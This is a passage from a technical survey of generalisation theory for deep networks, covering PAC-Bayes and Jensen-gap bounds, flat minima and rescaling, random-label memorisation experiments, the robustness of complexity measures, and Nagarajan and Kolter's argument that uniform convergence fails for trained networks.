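1. They ask how fast the Jensen gap on one example changes as w̄ moves. Noise affects this rate in two ways. It changes the slope of the loss, by an amount that depends on the loss's smoothness and on the Jacobian of the scores with respect to the weights. It also changes the Jacobian itself, by an amount that depends on the Hessians of the scores.
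2. Integrating along the line between two sets of weights shows how far apart their Jensen gaps can be on the training data.
3. A comparison theorem then bounds the Rademacher complexity by the expected maximum of a Gaussian process with distances at least as large. Over a ball of radius B, this maximum is easy to bound.

Suppose that the loss lies between 0 and 1, is H-smooth in the scores and has Lipschitz constant G. The Rademacher complexity of the Jensen gaps is then at most

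c·B·s·√((H²·J₁ + G²·J₂)/n),

where c can be √π. J₁ is roughly the fourth power of the Jacobian's Frobenius norm, averaged over the training examples, and J₂ is roughly the average squared Frobenius norm of the Hessians. Both also average over the noise and take upper limits over all w̄ in the class. If no Jensen gap exceeds s²M in size, the main theorem for bounded losses guarantees that, with probability at least 1−δ, every w̄ in the class satisfies

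test loss ≤ training loss + 2c·B·s·√((H²·J₁ + G²·J₂)/n) + 8s²M·√(2·ln(8/δ)/n) + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2n/δ))/(2(n−1))).

Both losses are for the single network with weights w̄. The noise affects only the other terms. A larger s reduces the PAC-Bayes term but raises the two terms for the Jensen gap. Smoothing has moved the complexity term from the losses to the Jensen gaps, but the bound still contains a Rademacher complexity, a norm limit and quantities that depend on the worst network in the class.

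### How the theorem compares with older bounds

A linear predictor with a single score shows the trade-off. The score's second derivatives are zero, so J₂ is zero. For inputs of length at most 1, the Jensen gaps have complexity at most H·B·s/√n. The table uses n = 10,000, B = 2.3, δ = 0.05 and the rounded ramp loss of width 1, for which H is about 4.9. P is centred at zero, and the weights have the maximum length, 2.3.

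| Noise s | Jensen gap, complexity term | Jensen gap, confidence term | PAC-Bayes term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.011 | 0.002 | 0.231 | 0.244 |
| 0.16 | 0.036 | 0.016 | 0.076 | 0.129 |
| 0.5 | 0.114 | 0.157 | 0.034 | 0.305 |
| 1 | 0.227 | 0.629 | 0.028 | 0.884 |

Lemire Paquin and colleagues found their bound for linear classifiers tighter than a classical Rademacher bound. This apparent advantage comes from the large confidence term in the version of the Rademacher theorem they used, not from smoothness. In this example, that version gives 0.191 for the classical bound. With the standard theorem's sharper confidence term, the classical bound falls to 0.113 and the new one to 0.117.

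A version of their theorem that keeps the kl divergence may give a tighter bound. On MNIST, its bound was tighter than the classical one at every norm limit they plotted.

Lemire Paquin and colleagues compare the kl version with a margin-based PAC-Bayes bound by Biggs and Guedj, using neural networks that they trained on MNIST, with one hidden layer and the error function as activation. Margin-based bounds of this kind avoid the Jensen gap by requiring that noise in the weights rarely changes a score by more than a fraction of the margin.

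At the true sample size, both bounds equal 1. To compare them, Lemire Paquin and colleagues substituted a sample size of 10¹¹ when varying the width and 6 × 10⁹ when varying the batch size. They also replaced the upper limits over the class in J₁ and J₂ with the largest values seen during training, so the numbers are not guarantees.

At the lower of two learning rates, doubling the width raised the new bound by 21% and the margin bound by 69%, even though the test error fell slightly. At the higher learning rate, the new bound rose by 30% and the margin bound by 37%.

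### The Jacobian and Hessian penalty

The theorem also suggests a regulariser. Lemire Paquin and colleagues add

λ·√(H²·j² + G²·k)

to the training loss, where j is the mean squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian and k is the corresponding mean for the Hessians, summed over the classes. They estimate both from a few random vectors, without computing the full matrices. The penalty uses the derivatives at the current weights, whereas the theorem needs limits that hold throughout the class, so it is not an upper bound on the complexity.

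They tested it on CIFAR-10 with an eight-layer convolutional network and a smooth activation function. With batches of 4,096 images, mean test accuracy over three runs was 78.8% without the penalty. The penalty raised it to 81.5% when they estimated the derivatives on 50 images at a time, and to 81.7% with 1,024 images. The improvement is clear, since the standard deviations were between 0.1 and 0.5 points. The gains were larger when they gave 20% of the images wrong labels.

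These experiments tuned the learning rate for the baseline and kept it fixed for the penalised network, which if anything favours the baseline. But they compared the penalty only with training without one and with other versions of the same penalty, so they do not show whether it improves on weight decay or on other methods for finding flat minima. Also penalising the norm of the weights brought no meaningful further gain in preliminary tests, although the norm limit B multiplies the same term in the theorem.

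### Flatness and rescaling

Both the PAC-Bayes bound and the new penalty favour flat minima. The idea goes back to the 1990s, when Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued that the weights at a flat minimum can be specified less precisely, and therefore described more briefly, than those at a sharp one. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020) turned this idea into a popular training method, SAM, which aims for a low loss throughout a small neighbourhood of the current weights.

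Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) object in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that common measures of flatness for ReLU networks depend on which weights represent a given function. Multiplying one layer by a positive α and dividing the next by α leaves every output unchanged, but it divides the second derivatives of the loss in the first layer by α² and multiplies those in the next by α².

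Take a network with one hidden unit, f(x) = w₂·max(0, w₁x), and a single training example with x = 1 and label 1. With the squared loss, any positive weights with w₁w₂ = 1 fit the example exactly, and the trace of the loss's Hessian is 2(w₁² + w₂²). The trace is 4 at w₁ = w₂ = 1 and about 20,000 at w₁ = 0.01 and w₂ = 100, although both choices of weights give the same function.

Dinh and colleagues prove that, for any minimum of a ReLU network with a non-zero Hessian, rescaling can make the Hessian's largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large. Another common measure is the highest loss within distance ε of the weights. Shrinking the first layer to length ε brings within that distance a network whose first layer is zero, which gives the same output for every input. A third measure, the volume of the connected region where the loss stays low, is infinite for every minimum with non-zero layers, so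 it cannot be used to rank them.

These results refute the claim that sharp minima always generalise badly, at least under these measures, but they are consistent with PAC-Bayes bounds, which measure flatness relative to the distance from a fixed P. Rescaling a network may move it far from the centre of P, which makes the bound worse, but a worse upper bound does not imply a larger generalisation gap. One can also look for a definition of flatness that rescaling does not affect.

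The CIFAR-10 experiments with the Jacobian and Hessian penalty support this last approach. The networks used batch normalisation, which standardises each unit's input over a batch, so the scale of the preceding weights has almost no effect on the network's output. Penalising derivatives with respect to the original weights did not meaningfully improve accuracy. The penalty helped when Lemire Paquin and colleagues calculated it for effective weights, which include the rescaling by batch normalisation, or for weights normalised layer by layer.

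### The flattest networks

The rescaling argument produces sharp networks that generalise well, but it leaves open whether the flattest networks always do. Wen, Li and Ma (2023) study this question in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*. Their inputs consist of d random signs, and the label is the product of the first two. They measure sharpness by the trace of the Hessian of the squared training loss. For a network that fits the data exactly, this is twice the average squared length of the gradient of the output with respect to the weights.

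For two-layer ReLU networks without offsets, flatness guarantees generalisation. Wen and colleagues prove that if n is at least of order d·ln d, the flattest exact fits have a limited norm. This norm is the sum over hidden units of the length of the input weights times the absolute output weight. Limiting this norm keeps the Rademacher complexity of the class to order √(d/n), and the test loss is of order d/n, up to logarithms.

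Adding offsets to the hidden units breaks the guarantee. Wen and colleagues build a network with one hidden unit for each training example.

1. Every input is a corner of a cube, so for each training input some direction gives it a higher score than all the others.
2. An offset places the unit's threshold just below that score, so that the unit is active on its own example and on no other input. A unit without an offset cannot do this, because it is active on about half of all inputs.
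3. The output weight of the unit supplies the correct label.

On any new input, all units are inactive and the network outputs 0, which counts as an error. With d = 30 and n = 100, its error rate is above 99.99999%.

Yet Wen and colleagues show that for any exact fit, the squared length of the gradient on each example must be at least 2√(d + 1), so the trace of the Hessian is at least 4√(d + 1), or about 22.3 at d = 30. The memorising network attains this minimum. A network with four active units that computes the product of the first two signs correctly for every input also attains it, so we cannot use flatness on the training data to distinguish between the two.

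Wen and colleagues then trained networks on 100 examples with d = 30, using SAM with one example per update. In the table, the simplified batch normalisation does not subtract the mean, and the simplified layer normalisation divides the hidden activations by their overall length. The theorem for batch normalisation also requires a specially structured training set.

| Two-layer ReLU network | All the flattest fits generalise | SAM generalised |
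|---|---|---|
| Without offsets | Yes | Yes |
| With offsets | No | No |
| With simplified batch normalisation | Yes | Yes |
| With simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

With offsets, SAM found a much flatter minimum than gradient descent with weight decay, but its test performance was much worse and deteriorated further after 4,000 passes through the data. Replacing the ReLU with the softplus, a smooth activation function, led to the same failure. In the last row, SAM generalised almost perfectly even though equally flat memorising networks exist, so its success there must depend on something besides flatness. Wen and colleagues do not identify what that is.

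### Flatness in practice

Defenders of flatness can reply that nobody trains networks like the memorising one. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) describes counterexamples such as those of Dinh and colleagues as pathological. It notes that methods like SAM improve accuracy on many tasks, and that sharpness measures were among the best predictors of generalisation in a comparison of more than 40 complexity measures. This reply is weaker against Wen and colleagues' result for networks with offsets, where a standard architecture and an established training method produced the failure, although on an artificial task.

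The correlation between sharpness and generalisation is weaker in newer settings. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) mostly examines transformers and includes definitions of sharpness that rescaling does not affect. In its experiments, sharpness did not correlate well with generalisation. It correlated instead with training settings such as the learning rate, which could be positively or negatively correlated with generalisation depending on the set-up. In several cases, sharper minima had lower error on data from a different distribution.

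*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) compares minima reached with different amounts of data. Weights trained on a large data set tend to lie at sharp minima of the loss on a smaller one, yet they generalise better than any of the flat minima found in experiments on the smaller set. The worst minima were also sharp. The paper favours the explanation that training usually ends at flat minima because they occupy more volume in weight space, even where better sharp minima exist. If so, searching for flatter minima can help an optimiser avoid the worst solutions but still miss the best ones.

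## Networks that fit random labels, and bounds measured on trained networks

Most Rademacher bounds computed so far for deep networks are vacuous. Each is only an upper limit on the true complexity, so a sharper proof might still bring it below 1, but a 2016 experiment rules this out for the class of all networks with a standard architecture.

### The experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained image classifiers on the true labels, and then again after replacing every training label with a random one. Random labels have no connection with the images, so a network can fit them only by memorising. With the same training settings, the networks fitted almost all the random labels, and training took only a small constant factor longer than on the true labels. Zhang and colleagues had expected training to fail or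 slow down a lot.

On CIFAR-10, they used small versions of two convolutional networks, Inception and AlexNet, and two fully connected networks with hidden layers of 512 units. All four have 24 to 35 parameters per training image. The table gives accuracies in per cent. Random cropping is a form of data augmentation, which trains the network on altered copies of the images.

| Network | Test, no regulariser | Test, weight decay | Test, random crops | Test, both | Training, random labels |
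|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 85.75 | 86.03 | 89.31 | 89.05 | 100 |
| Inception without batch normalisation | 82.00 | 83.00 | – | – | 100 |
| AlexNet | 76.07 | 77.36 | 79.66 | 81.22 | 99.82 |
| Three hidden layers | 52.39 | 53.35 | – | – | 100 |
| One hidden layer | 50.51 | 50.39 | – | – | 99.34 |

Every network fitted at least 99.8% of the true training labels. After training on random labels, the networks had a test accuracy of about 10%, the same as guessing. They also reached zero training error when Zhang and colleagues replaced the images with random noise.

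Weight decay made little difference on CIFAR-10, while random crops added 3 to 4 points. Zhang and colleagues also trained the full-size Inception V3 on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. Regularisers had a larger effect there than on CIFAR-10.

| Labels | Regularisers | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | augmentation, dropout, weight decay | 92.18 | 77.84 | 14.3 |
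| True | augmentation | 92.33 | 72.95 | 19.4 |
| True | weight decay | 90.60 | 67.18 | 23.4 |
| True | none | 99.53 | 59.80 | 39.7 |
| Random | dropout, weight decay | 91.18 | 0.09 | 91.1 |
| Random | weight decay | 87.81 | 0.12 | 87.7 |
| Random | none | 95.20 | 0.11 | 95.1 |

Together, the regularisers narrowed the gap on true labels from 40 points to 14. Even without them, the network classified 59.8% of the test images correctly, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. With dropout and weight decay, it still memorised 91% of more than a million random labels. Zhang and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for controlling the gap.

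### From a perfect fit to a vacuous bound

The definition of Rademacher complexity closely resembles this experiment. The complexity term for the error rate equals 1 if, for every sign pattern, some function in the class makes errors exactly where the sign is plus. We can look for such a function by keeping the true label wherever the sign is minus, putting a random wrong label wherever it is plus, and training a network on the result. If the network fits these labels perfectly, it is such a function.

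Zhang and colleagues ran almost exactly this test. In one series of CIFAR-10 experiments, they replaced each label with probability p by a class drawn uniformly from all ten, so each label was wrong with probability 0.9p. At p = 5/9, half the labels are wrong, as the sign patterns require. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every value of p tested, from 0 to 1.

One training run is enough to estimate the average over all patterns. Reversing one sign changes the maximum by at most 2/n. By McDiarmid's inequality, the value for a single random pattern is therefore within about 0.011 of the average at n = 50,000, with 95% confidence in each direction. A perfect fit then implies a complexity term of at least about 0.98. The sampling term adds 0.02, so the theorem's upper bound on the test error rate is about 1 at best, while guessing gives an error rate of 0.9.

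The proof of the theorem is not the problem either, because training and test error really are far apart for some networks in the class. A network can fit the true labels on half of the images and wrong labels on the other half. Its error rates on the two halves are then 0 and 1, so its test error rate must differ from one of them by at least 1/2. Any guarantee that limits the difference in both directions for the whole class must allow for such networks.

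Zhang and colleagues kept the training settings fixed, so even the class of networks that their procedure returns across all possible labellings of the images has close to the maximum complexity. This counts against the view that training effectively searches a much simpler class than the whole architecture. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) similarly argues that if the effective class were simple, random labels would have produced a high training error.

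### Norms and margins remain possible explanations

The experiment does not rule out bounds for a subset of networks with this architecture, such as those with small norms or large margins. Zhang and colleagues prove that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any n labels, where d is the input dimension. For their cropped CIFAR-10 images, that is about 102,000 weights, a twelfth of the number in their smallest network.

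1. Project the inputs onto a direction that gives each a different value, and sort them so that x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ.
2. Give hidden unit j the output max(0, x − bⱼ), with its threshold bⱼ below xⱼ and just above the previous point. Unit j is then inactive on all earlier points.
3. Choose the output weights one at a time. The first unit fits the first label, the second corrects the output at the second point without affecting the first, and so on.

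The output weights can be very large. If the projected points are evenly spaced between 0 and 1 and the labels alternate between +1 and −1, the weights are around 4n, or 200,000 for CIFAR-10. A limit on norms can therefore exclude this network even though a limit on the number of weights does not. The AlexNet measurements of Bartlett and colleagues are consistent with this, since networks trained on random labels had clearly smaller normalised margins.

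But the norm limit that weight decay guarantees in advance is too weak for this purpose. Inception and the fully connected networks still fitted random CIFAR-10 labels perfectly with weight decay. If their penalised loss was below that of the all-zero network, they belong to the class that the penalty permits. AlexNet with weight decay failed to converge on random labels. The penalty may have excluded every network that fits them, or training may just not have found one. A useful bound would have to rely on the norms and margins of a network trained on true labels.

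Even for linear predictors, a smaller norm does not always mean a smaller test error. Zhang and colleagues fitted MNIST exactly with a kernel method, choosing the solution with the smallest norm. Preprocessing the images with wavelets halved the test error, from 1.2% to 0.6%, but raised the norm from about 220 to 390. However, preprocessing also changes the lengths of the inputs, and the Rademacher bound depends on the product of norm and input length, so the two norms are not directly comparable.

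### Do the measures follow the gap?

A vacuous bound could still be informative if it rose and fell with the generalisation gap. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* for more than 40 complexity measures, some from bounds and others from experiments. Defenders of flatness cite this large comparison.

Their main analysis uses 2,187 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of three values of seven settings: batch size, dropout rate, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. Repeated runs and a second data set, SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, bring the total above 10,000. They trained every network to a target cross-entropy loss of 0.01, because otherwise the training loss alone could predict the gap.

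Jiang and colleagues scored each measure by comparing pairs of networks. A pair counts +1 if the network with the larger measure also has the larger gap, and −1 if it has the smaller gap. The average is Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance and −1 for a reversed ranking. They computed it over all the networks and among networks that differ in only one setting. In the table, the path norm combines the products of weights along every path through the network. Sharpness is the inverse of the largest perturbation the network tolerates, measured relative to the size of each weight.

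| Measure | Only dropout varies | Only weight decay varies | Only depth varies | All networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound | −0.762 | −0.073 | −0.908 | −0.537 |
| Frobenius distance from starting weights | −0.833 | −0.669 | 0.526 | −0.263 |
| Norm of all weights | −0.516 | 0.124 | 0.330 | 0.073 |
| Inverse of the margin | −0.593 | −0.211 | 0.758 | 0.124 |
| Path norm | 0.270 | 0.338 | 0.934 | 0.373 |
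| Sharpness | 0.148 | 0.741 | 0.824 | 0.484 |
| The setting itself | 0.969 | 0.735 | 0.909 | – |

The last row ranks networks by the setting alone, in the order practitioners would expect. More dropout almost always meant a smaller gap, but it also raised the spectral bound, so the bound ranked about 88% of these pairs in the wrong order. When only weight decay varied, the spectral bound did no better than chance. The bound could explain the effect of either regulariser only if it fell along with the gap.

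Jiang and colleagues call the norms' growth under dropout unexpected. The growth is consistent with Arora and colleagues' objection that dropout alone does not limit the weights. Stopping every network at the same loss may also contribute, if networks trained with dropout need larger weights to reach it.

The path norm did better, with a positive correlation for every setting. Sharpness did best overall among the measures in the table, though its correlation for dropout was very weak. For comparison, ranking networks by their true gap plus random noise of two percentage points would score 0.714.

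A measure can correlate with the gap without causing it, because a setting could change both independently. Jiang and colleagues therefore also asked how much information a measure gives about the gap once any two of the settings are known. By this test, the spectral bound was the most informative of the norm-based measures, mainly because it reflects depth, but it tended to rise as the gap fell, the opposite of what it should do. They also explain why penalising a measure during training is a poor test of whether it matters. The penalty can make training harder, and it may change nothing if ordinary training already keeps the measure low.

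### Averages that hide failures

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, object to judging a theory by its average performance, because an average conceals the fault in a theory that predicts the generalisation gap well under most changes but always fails under one. They made 1.6 million comparisons using 24 measures, on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Each comparison changed one setting: learning rate, width, depth, number of training examples or data set. They trained ten networks with different random seeds for each combination of settings, and discarded comparisons in which the gaps differed by less than the noise.

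For every one of the 24 measures, there was at least one change of setting for which it ranked the networks wrongly with all seeds. The results for individual settings were more varied:

- Most measures correctly fell when the training set grew, but some did not. In some shallow, narrow networks, the bound based on the product of Frobenius norms rose, because the norms grew faster than √n.
- No measure was reliable when depth changed, although some PAC-Bayes measures worked for many of the changes.
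- Changes in width had so little effect on the gap that only 328 of 4,000 comparisons were left after removing noise, and every measure failed almost completely on at least one of them.
- Norm-based measures did better than the others when the learning rate changed.

Dziugaite and colleagues used no dropout and did not vary weight decay, so their study does not test explanations of those regularisers. It does show that a measure can fail even for changes as simple as adding a layer. They suggest that norms partly result from the data and the training method, so a norm can track the gap under one set of conditions without causing it, and stop tracking it when the conditions change. More recently, *Position* (2025) used three convolutional architectures and two image data sets to argue again that many generalisation measures are fragile.

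### A limit on bounds of this kind

Perhaps the right measure is still to be found. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, prove that no measure can be accurate everywhere. They consider bounds of the form

test loss < training loss + C(f, S),

where C depends only on the trained predictor f, the training set S and the class of predictors. A bound is uniformly tight if the two sides are close for every learning method and every distribution of data. They also use their own definition of an overparameterised setting: one in which no learning method can succeed on most of the possible distributions with n examples. Having more parameters than examples is not enough by itself.

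Suppose a class can label some set of d inputs in every possible way. We draw the inputs uniformly from this set, choose the true labelling at random, and let n be at most d/2.

1. Suppose that the learning method happens to return exactly the true labelling. Its test error is 0.
2. Suppose instead that it returns a random labelling that agrees with the training data. At least d − n inputs are not in the training set, and on those it is wrong half the time. Its test error therefore averages at least (d − n)/(2d), which is at least 1/4.
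3. In both cases, C receives a training set and a random labelling that fits it, with the same joint distribution. No formula can tell the two cases apart. In at least one of them, any estimate of the test error is off by (d − n)/(4d) or more, at least 1/8, with probability of about 1/2.

A valid upper bound has to hold in the second case, so it must be loose in the first. Gastpar and colleagues argue that this theorem covers Rademacher bounds, norm-based bounds and PAC-Bayes flatness measures when they are applied to large networks, but acknowledge that others may disagree. The theorem does not apply to estimates from a validation set, because they use data outside S.

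The argument's weak point as an account of real networks is that the true labelling is chosen at random. Most of the 2^d labellings of a set of photographs are as meaningless as the random labels used by Zhang and colleagues. The theorem does not rule out a tight bound for ordinary photographs with sensible labels and networks trained by gradient descent, but it implies that a proof of tightness has to use some fact about the data or the training method.

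Knowing the training method does not always help. Gastpar and colleagues consider d-bit inputs labelled by parity, meaning whether a fixed subset of the bits contains an odd number of ones. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a learner that returns a parity function has a test error of either 0 or 1/2. Suppose that, given n < d examples, the learner returns a member of an n-dimensional family of parity functions whenever one fits. It does well if the true function belongs to the family. But when the true function is outside the family, a member often fits the data anyway, and the learner returns the wrong function.

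Even with a complete description of such a learner, no formula can estimate its test error to within 1/4 with probability 0.86 for every parity function. In a version with 11 labels, the test error is either 0 or 10/11, and no formula can estimate it to within 0.45 with probability above 0.6. Choosing between the two values by coin toss would succeed with probability 0.5. The result applies to at least some neural networks, because some can learn parities by stochastic gradient descent. Gastpar and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a bound state which distributions or learning methods they expect it to be tight for.

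### A reported Rademacher bound below one

Truong (2022), in *On Rademacher Complexity-based Generalization Bounds for Deep Learning*, reports a non-vacuous Rademacher bound for a convolutional network, and believes it is the first. The network, trained on 12,665 MNIST images, distinguishes the digits 0 and 1. It has two convolutional layers with 3 × 3 filters, a dense layer and sigmoid activations.

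Truong's contraction lemmas treat a whole layer at once and measure its output by the largest entry. The sigmoid has Lipschitz constant 1/4, so each layer multiplies the complexity by a quarter of the largest total absolute weight into any of its units. Apart from a small correction, the bound is

R ≤ √((d + 1)/n) · P,

where P is the product of these three factors. With d = 784 pixels, the square root is 0.249. Truong obtains R ≤ 0.00504 and, with a margin of 0.5 and δ = 0.05, a bound of 0.121 on the error rate. The actual test error was 0.00095.

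The complexity term in the final bound is 4M·R/γ for M classes and margin γ, so the method suits problems with few classes. Here that term is 0.081, the sampling terms add 0.033, and the remaining 0.007 is the share of training images with a margin below 0.5.

These figures cannot all be correct for one network. The value of R implies that P is about 0.02, and P limits how much the network's scores can change between inputs. Truong scales the inputs so that no entry exceeds 1 in size, so two images differ by at most 2 in any pixel, and no score can differ between them by more than 2P = 0.04. But with a margin of 0.5 on images of both digits, the score for 0 minus the score for 1 is at least 0.5 on an image of a 0 and at most −0.5 on an image of a 1, so at least one of the scores must differ by at least 0.5 between the two images.

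No choice of margin avoids this problem. A network can reach a margin of γ on at least one image of each digit only if P is at least γ/2. The complexity term is then at least (8/γ)·0.249·(γ/2) = 0.996, and the sampling terms push the total above 1. If the network reaches the margin on no image of one digit, the training term is at least 0.47. So the formula cannot give a bound near 0.12 for this data set.

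The discrepancy probably comes from the second convolutional layer. The formula includes only nine weights per filter, which is correct if each filter takes input from one channel of the layer below. In a standard network, each of the 64 filters takes input from all 32 channels, so its total absolute weight can be up to 32 times as large. An increase of that size would raise the complexity term to about 2.6. Truong's experiment therefore does not show that a Rademacher bound can be non-vacuous for a trained convolutional network.

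### Newer bounds for language models

Recent non-vacuous bounds for language models avoid measuring the complexity of all the weights. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) says that bounds based on Rademacher complexity are often vacuous for these models. It studies prompt optimisation, which keeps the weights fixed and searches for a better text instruction. The set of possible prompts is finite but large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and prompts of 20 tokens, the finite-class bound from Hoeffding's inequality is 1.05 for 100 examples and 0.33 for 1,000. To get useful guarantees from small samples, the paper uses PAC-Bayes bounds with a more informative prior distribution over prompts. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) addresses the same problem for training on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically.

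*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bounds the loss of whole language models using the number of active features in a dictionary of about 20,000, rather than the number of weights. The table gives losses in bits, and a bound is vacuous if it exceeds the loss from assigning every token the same probability.

| Model | Calibration size | Measured loss | Bound | Uniform guess |
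|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 32,000 | 7.37 | 20.11 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 Small | 200,000 | 7.37 | 14.84 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B | 32,000 | 6.44 | 15.42 | 17.97 |
| Gemma-2B | 200,000 | 6.43 | 13.60 | 17.97 |

With the larger calibration set, both bounds are non-vacuous, but they are about twice the measured loss. The bound for GPT-2 Small is less than one bit better than guessing. The larger model has the lower bound, whereas a bound that grows with the number of weights would be lower for the smaller one.

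## Trained networks for which uniform convergence fails

The random-label experiments rule out useful bounds for the class of all networks with a given architecture, but not for the much smaller class of networks that training produces from correctly labelled data. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, construct problems in which uniform bounds fail even for this smaller class. The trained predictors make almost no errors on new data, yet any uniform bound that limits the gap between training and test error in both directions is close to 1.

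### The tightest uniform bound

Nagarajan and Kolter shrink the class as far as the learning algorithm and the data distribution allow. Choose a set T of training samples with total probability at least 1−δ, which leaves out unusual samples. Let H contain only the predictors that the algorithm returns when it trains on a sample in T. The tightest uniform bound is the smallest ε for which some choice of T satisfies

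|test loss of h − average loss of h on S| ≤ ε for every S in T and every h in H.

A smaller class would leave out typical outputs of the algorithm, so it could not give a guarantee that holds with probability 1−δ. Every two-sided uniform bound for this algorithm and distribution is therefore at least ε. The generalisation gap compares the test loss of a predictor h with its loss on the sample that produced it, but uniform convergence also compares that test loss with h's loss on every other typical sample S.

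### One signal direction and many noise directions

In the linear example, each input has one signal coordinate and d noise coordinates. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the signal coordinate equals 2y/√n, so its sign gives the label. (Nagarajan and Kolter allow the signal to lie along any direction in a few coordinates.) The noise coordinates are independent normal variables with variance 32/d, which gives the noise vector a squared length of about 32. A linear predictor starts at zero and takes one gradient step per training example to increase y·f(x). Each step adds yᵢxᵢ to the weights, so training ends at

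w = y₁x₁ + … + yₙxₙ.

The signal weight is then 2√n, which adds 2√n · 2/√n = 4 to the margin on every input. The noise weights are the signed sum of the training examples' noise vectors.

A mirrored copy of the training sample keeps each label and signal coordinate but reverses the sign of every noise coordinate. With n = 10 and d = 10,240, the average margins are as follows.

| Input | Signal | Overlap with its own noise vector in w | Margin |
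|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | 32 | 36 |
| New example | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Mirrored training example | 4 | −32 | −28 |

Chance overlaps with the noise vectors of other examples change each margin by a random amount with standard deviation 32√(n/d), which is 1 here. The predictor misclassifies a new example only if this amount is below −4, which has a probability of about 0.00003. So it correctly classifies all ten training examples and nearly every new example, but misclassifies all ten mirrored examples.

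The noise is symmetric around zero, so the mirrored sample, which reverses the noise's sign, has the same distribution as the original.

### Why the bound is nearly vacuous

One might hope to exclude the mirrored samples from T. But every predictor has a different mirrored sample, and one set T has to serve for all of them. Draw a training sample S at random, for any choice of T, and consider four things that could go wrong:

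1. S is not in T. This has probability at most δ.
2. The mirrored copy of S is not in T. This also has probability at most δ, because the copy has the same distribution as S.
3. The predictor trained on S has a test error above some small ε. For large enough d, this has probability at most δ.
4. The predictor trained on S classifies some mirrored example correctly. For large enough d, this has probability at most 2δ/3.

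The total is at most 11δ/3, which is below 1 when δ ≤ 1/4, so at least one sample avoids all four problems. For that sample, the predictor is in H and the mirrored copy is in T. The predictor has a test error of at most ε but an error of 1 on the mirrored copy, so the tightest uniform bound is at least 1−ε. With δ = 0.05, more than 80% of samples avoid all four problems.

The standard Rademacher bound for linear predictors fails here because its complexity term does not shrink as n grows. The weights have length 6√n, the inputs have length about 5.7, and the training margin is about 36, so the term is 2 · 6√n · 5.7/(36√n), or about 1.9 for every n. Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem rules out lowering the bound much below 1 by describing w more precisely, for instance by fixing the signal weight and treating the noise weights as roughly a normal vector. Reversing the sign of every loss leaves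 the Rademacher complexity unchanged, so the Rademacher theorem limits the gap in both directions, and its bound for H must also be close to 1.

Letting the bound depend on the trained weights does not help either, because a guarantee for the predictor trained on S must also hold for that predictor on the mirrored sample, whether the guarantee uses a norm, a margin or a grid of radii.

### Two spheres

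The second example uses an ordinary ReLU network and has no separate noise coordinates. The inputs have 1,000 dimensions, with one class uniform on a sphere of radius 1 and the other uniform on a sphere of radius 1.1 with the same centre. Nagarajan and Kolter trained two-layer networks with 100,000 hidden units on 4,096 to 65,536 examples, using stochastic gradient descent with batches of 64. They stopped training when 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10.

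Test error fell roughly as 1/√n. The mirrored sample consists of every training point moved to the nearest point on the other sphere, with its label switched, and it follows the original distribution. The networks misclassified all of it, even at the largest training sizes. Plots show that this happens because the decision boundary bulges outwards around a training point, far enough to include the nearest point of the other class. Around random new points, the boundary mostly runs between the spheres.

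This failure depends on the setting. With an outer radius of 2, the networks classified both the test data and the mirrored sample perfectly, so the argument gives no lower bound. The misclassification of the mirrored sample also weakens if the training set is too large for the width and the input dimension. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks in general learn a simple large-scale boundary with many small fluctuations, but their experiment shows this only for the spheres.

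### Bounds that grow with the training set

Measurements on MNIST led Nagarajan and Kolter to these examples. They trained fully connected networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 with one example per update, and again stopped when 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. As n increased, test error fell like n^(−0.43), but the product of spectral norms grew in proportion to n, and the distance of the weights from their starting values grew at least like n^0.4. Because of these growing norms, the spectral bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky and a related PAC-Bayes bound both grew at least like n^0.68, despite their 1/√n factors. At these rates, quadrupling the data cuts the test error by 45% but multiplies the bounds by at least 2.6.

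The table gives the rates for three settings.

| Network | Test error | Norm-based bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Depth 5, one example per update | n^(−0.43) | n^0.68 |
| Depth 5, 32 examples per update | n^(−0.44) | n^(−0.23) |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | n^(−0.35) | n^(−0.07) |

The bounds therefore do not always grow, but even where they fell, they fell more slowly than the test error. At a fixed n of 16,384, smaller batches lowered the test error but raised the bounds about a hundredfold. When the median training margin replaced the margin of 10, the bounds still grew like n^0.48, and the training term rose to 1/2.

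A growing bound does not by itself prove that uniform convergence fails, because a bound based on a better norm might not grow. In the linear example, however, the weights grow like √n as they absorb more noise vectors, and no choice of norm can make a two-sided bound useful.

### Consequences for regularisers and smoothing

When the mirrored-sample argument applies, any class that contains the algorithm's typical outputs has a two-sided bound near 1. Restricting the class further while keeping those outputs cannot tighten the bound, no matter how one computes the complexity term. A regulariser can improve the bound only by changing which predictors training returns.

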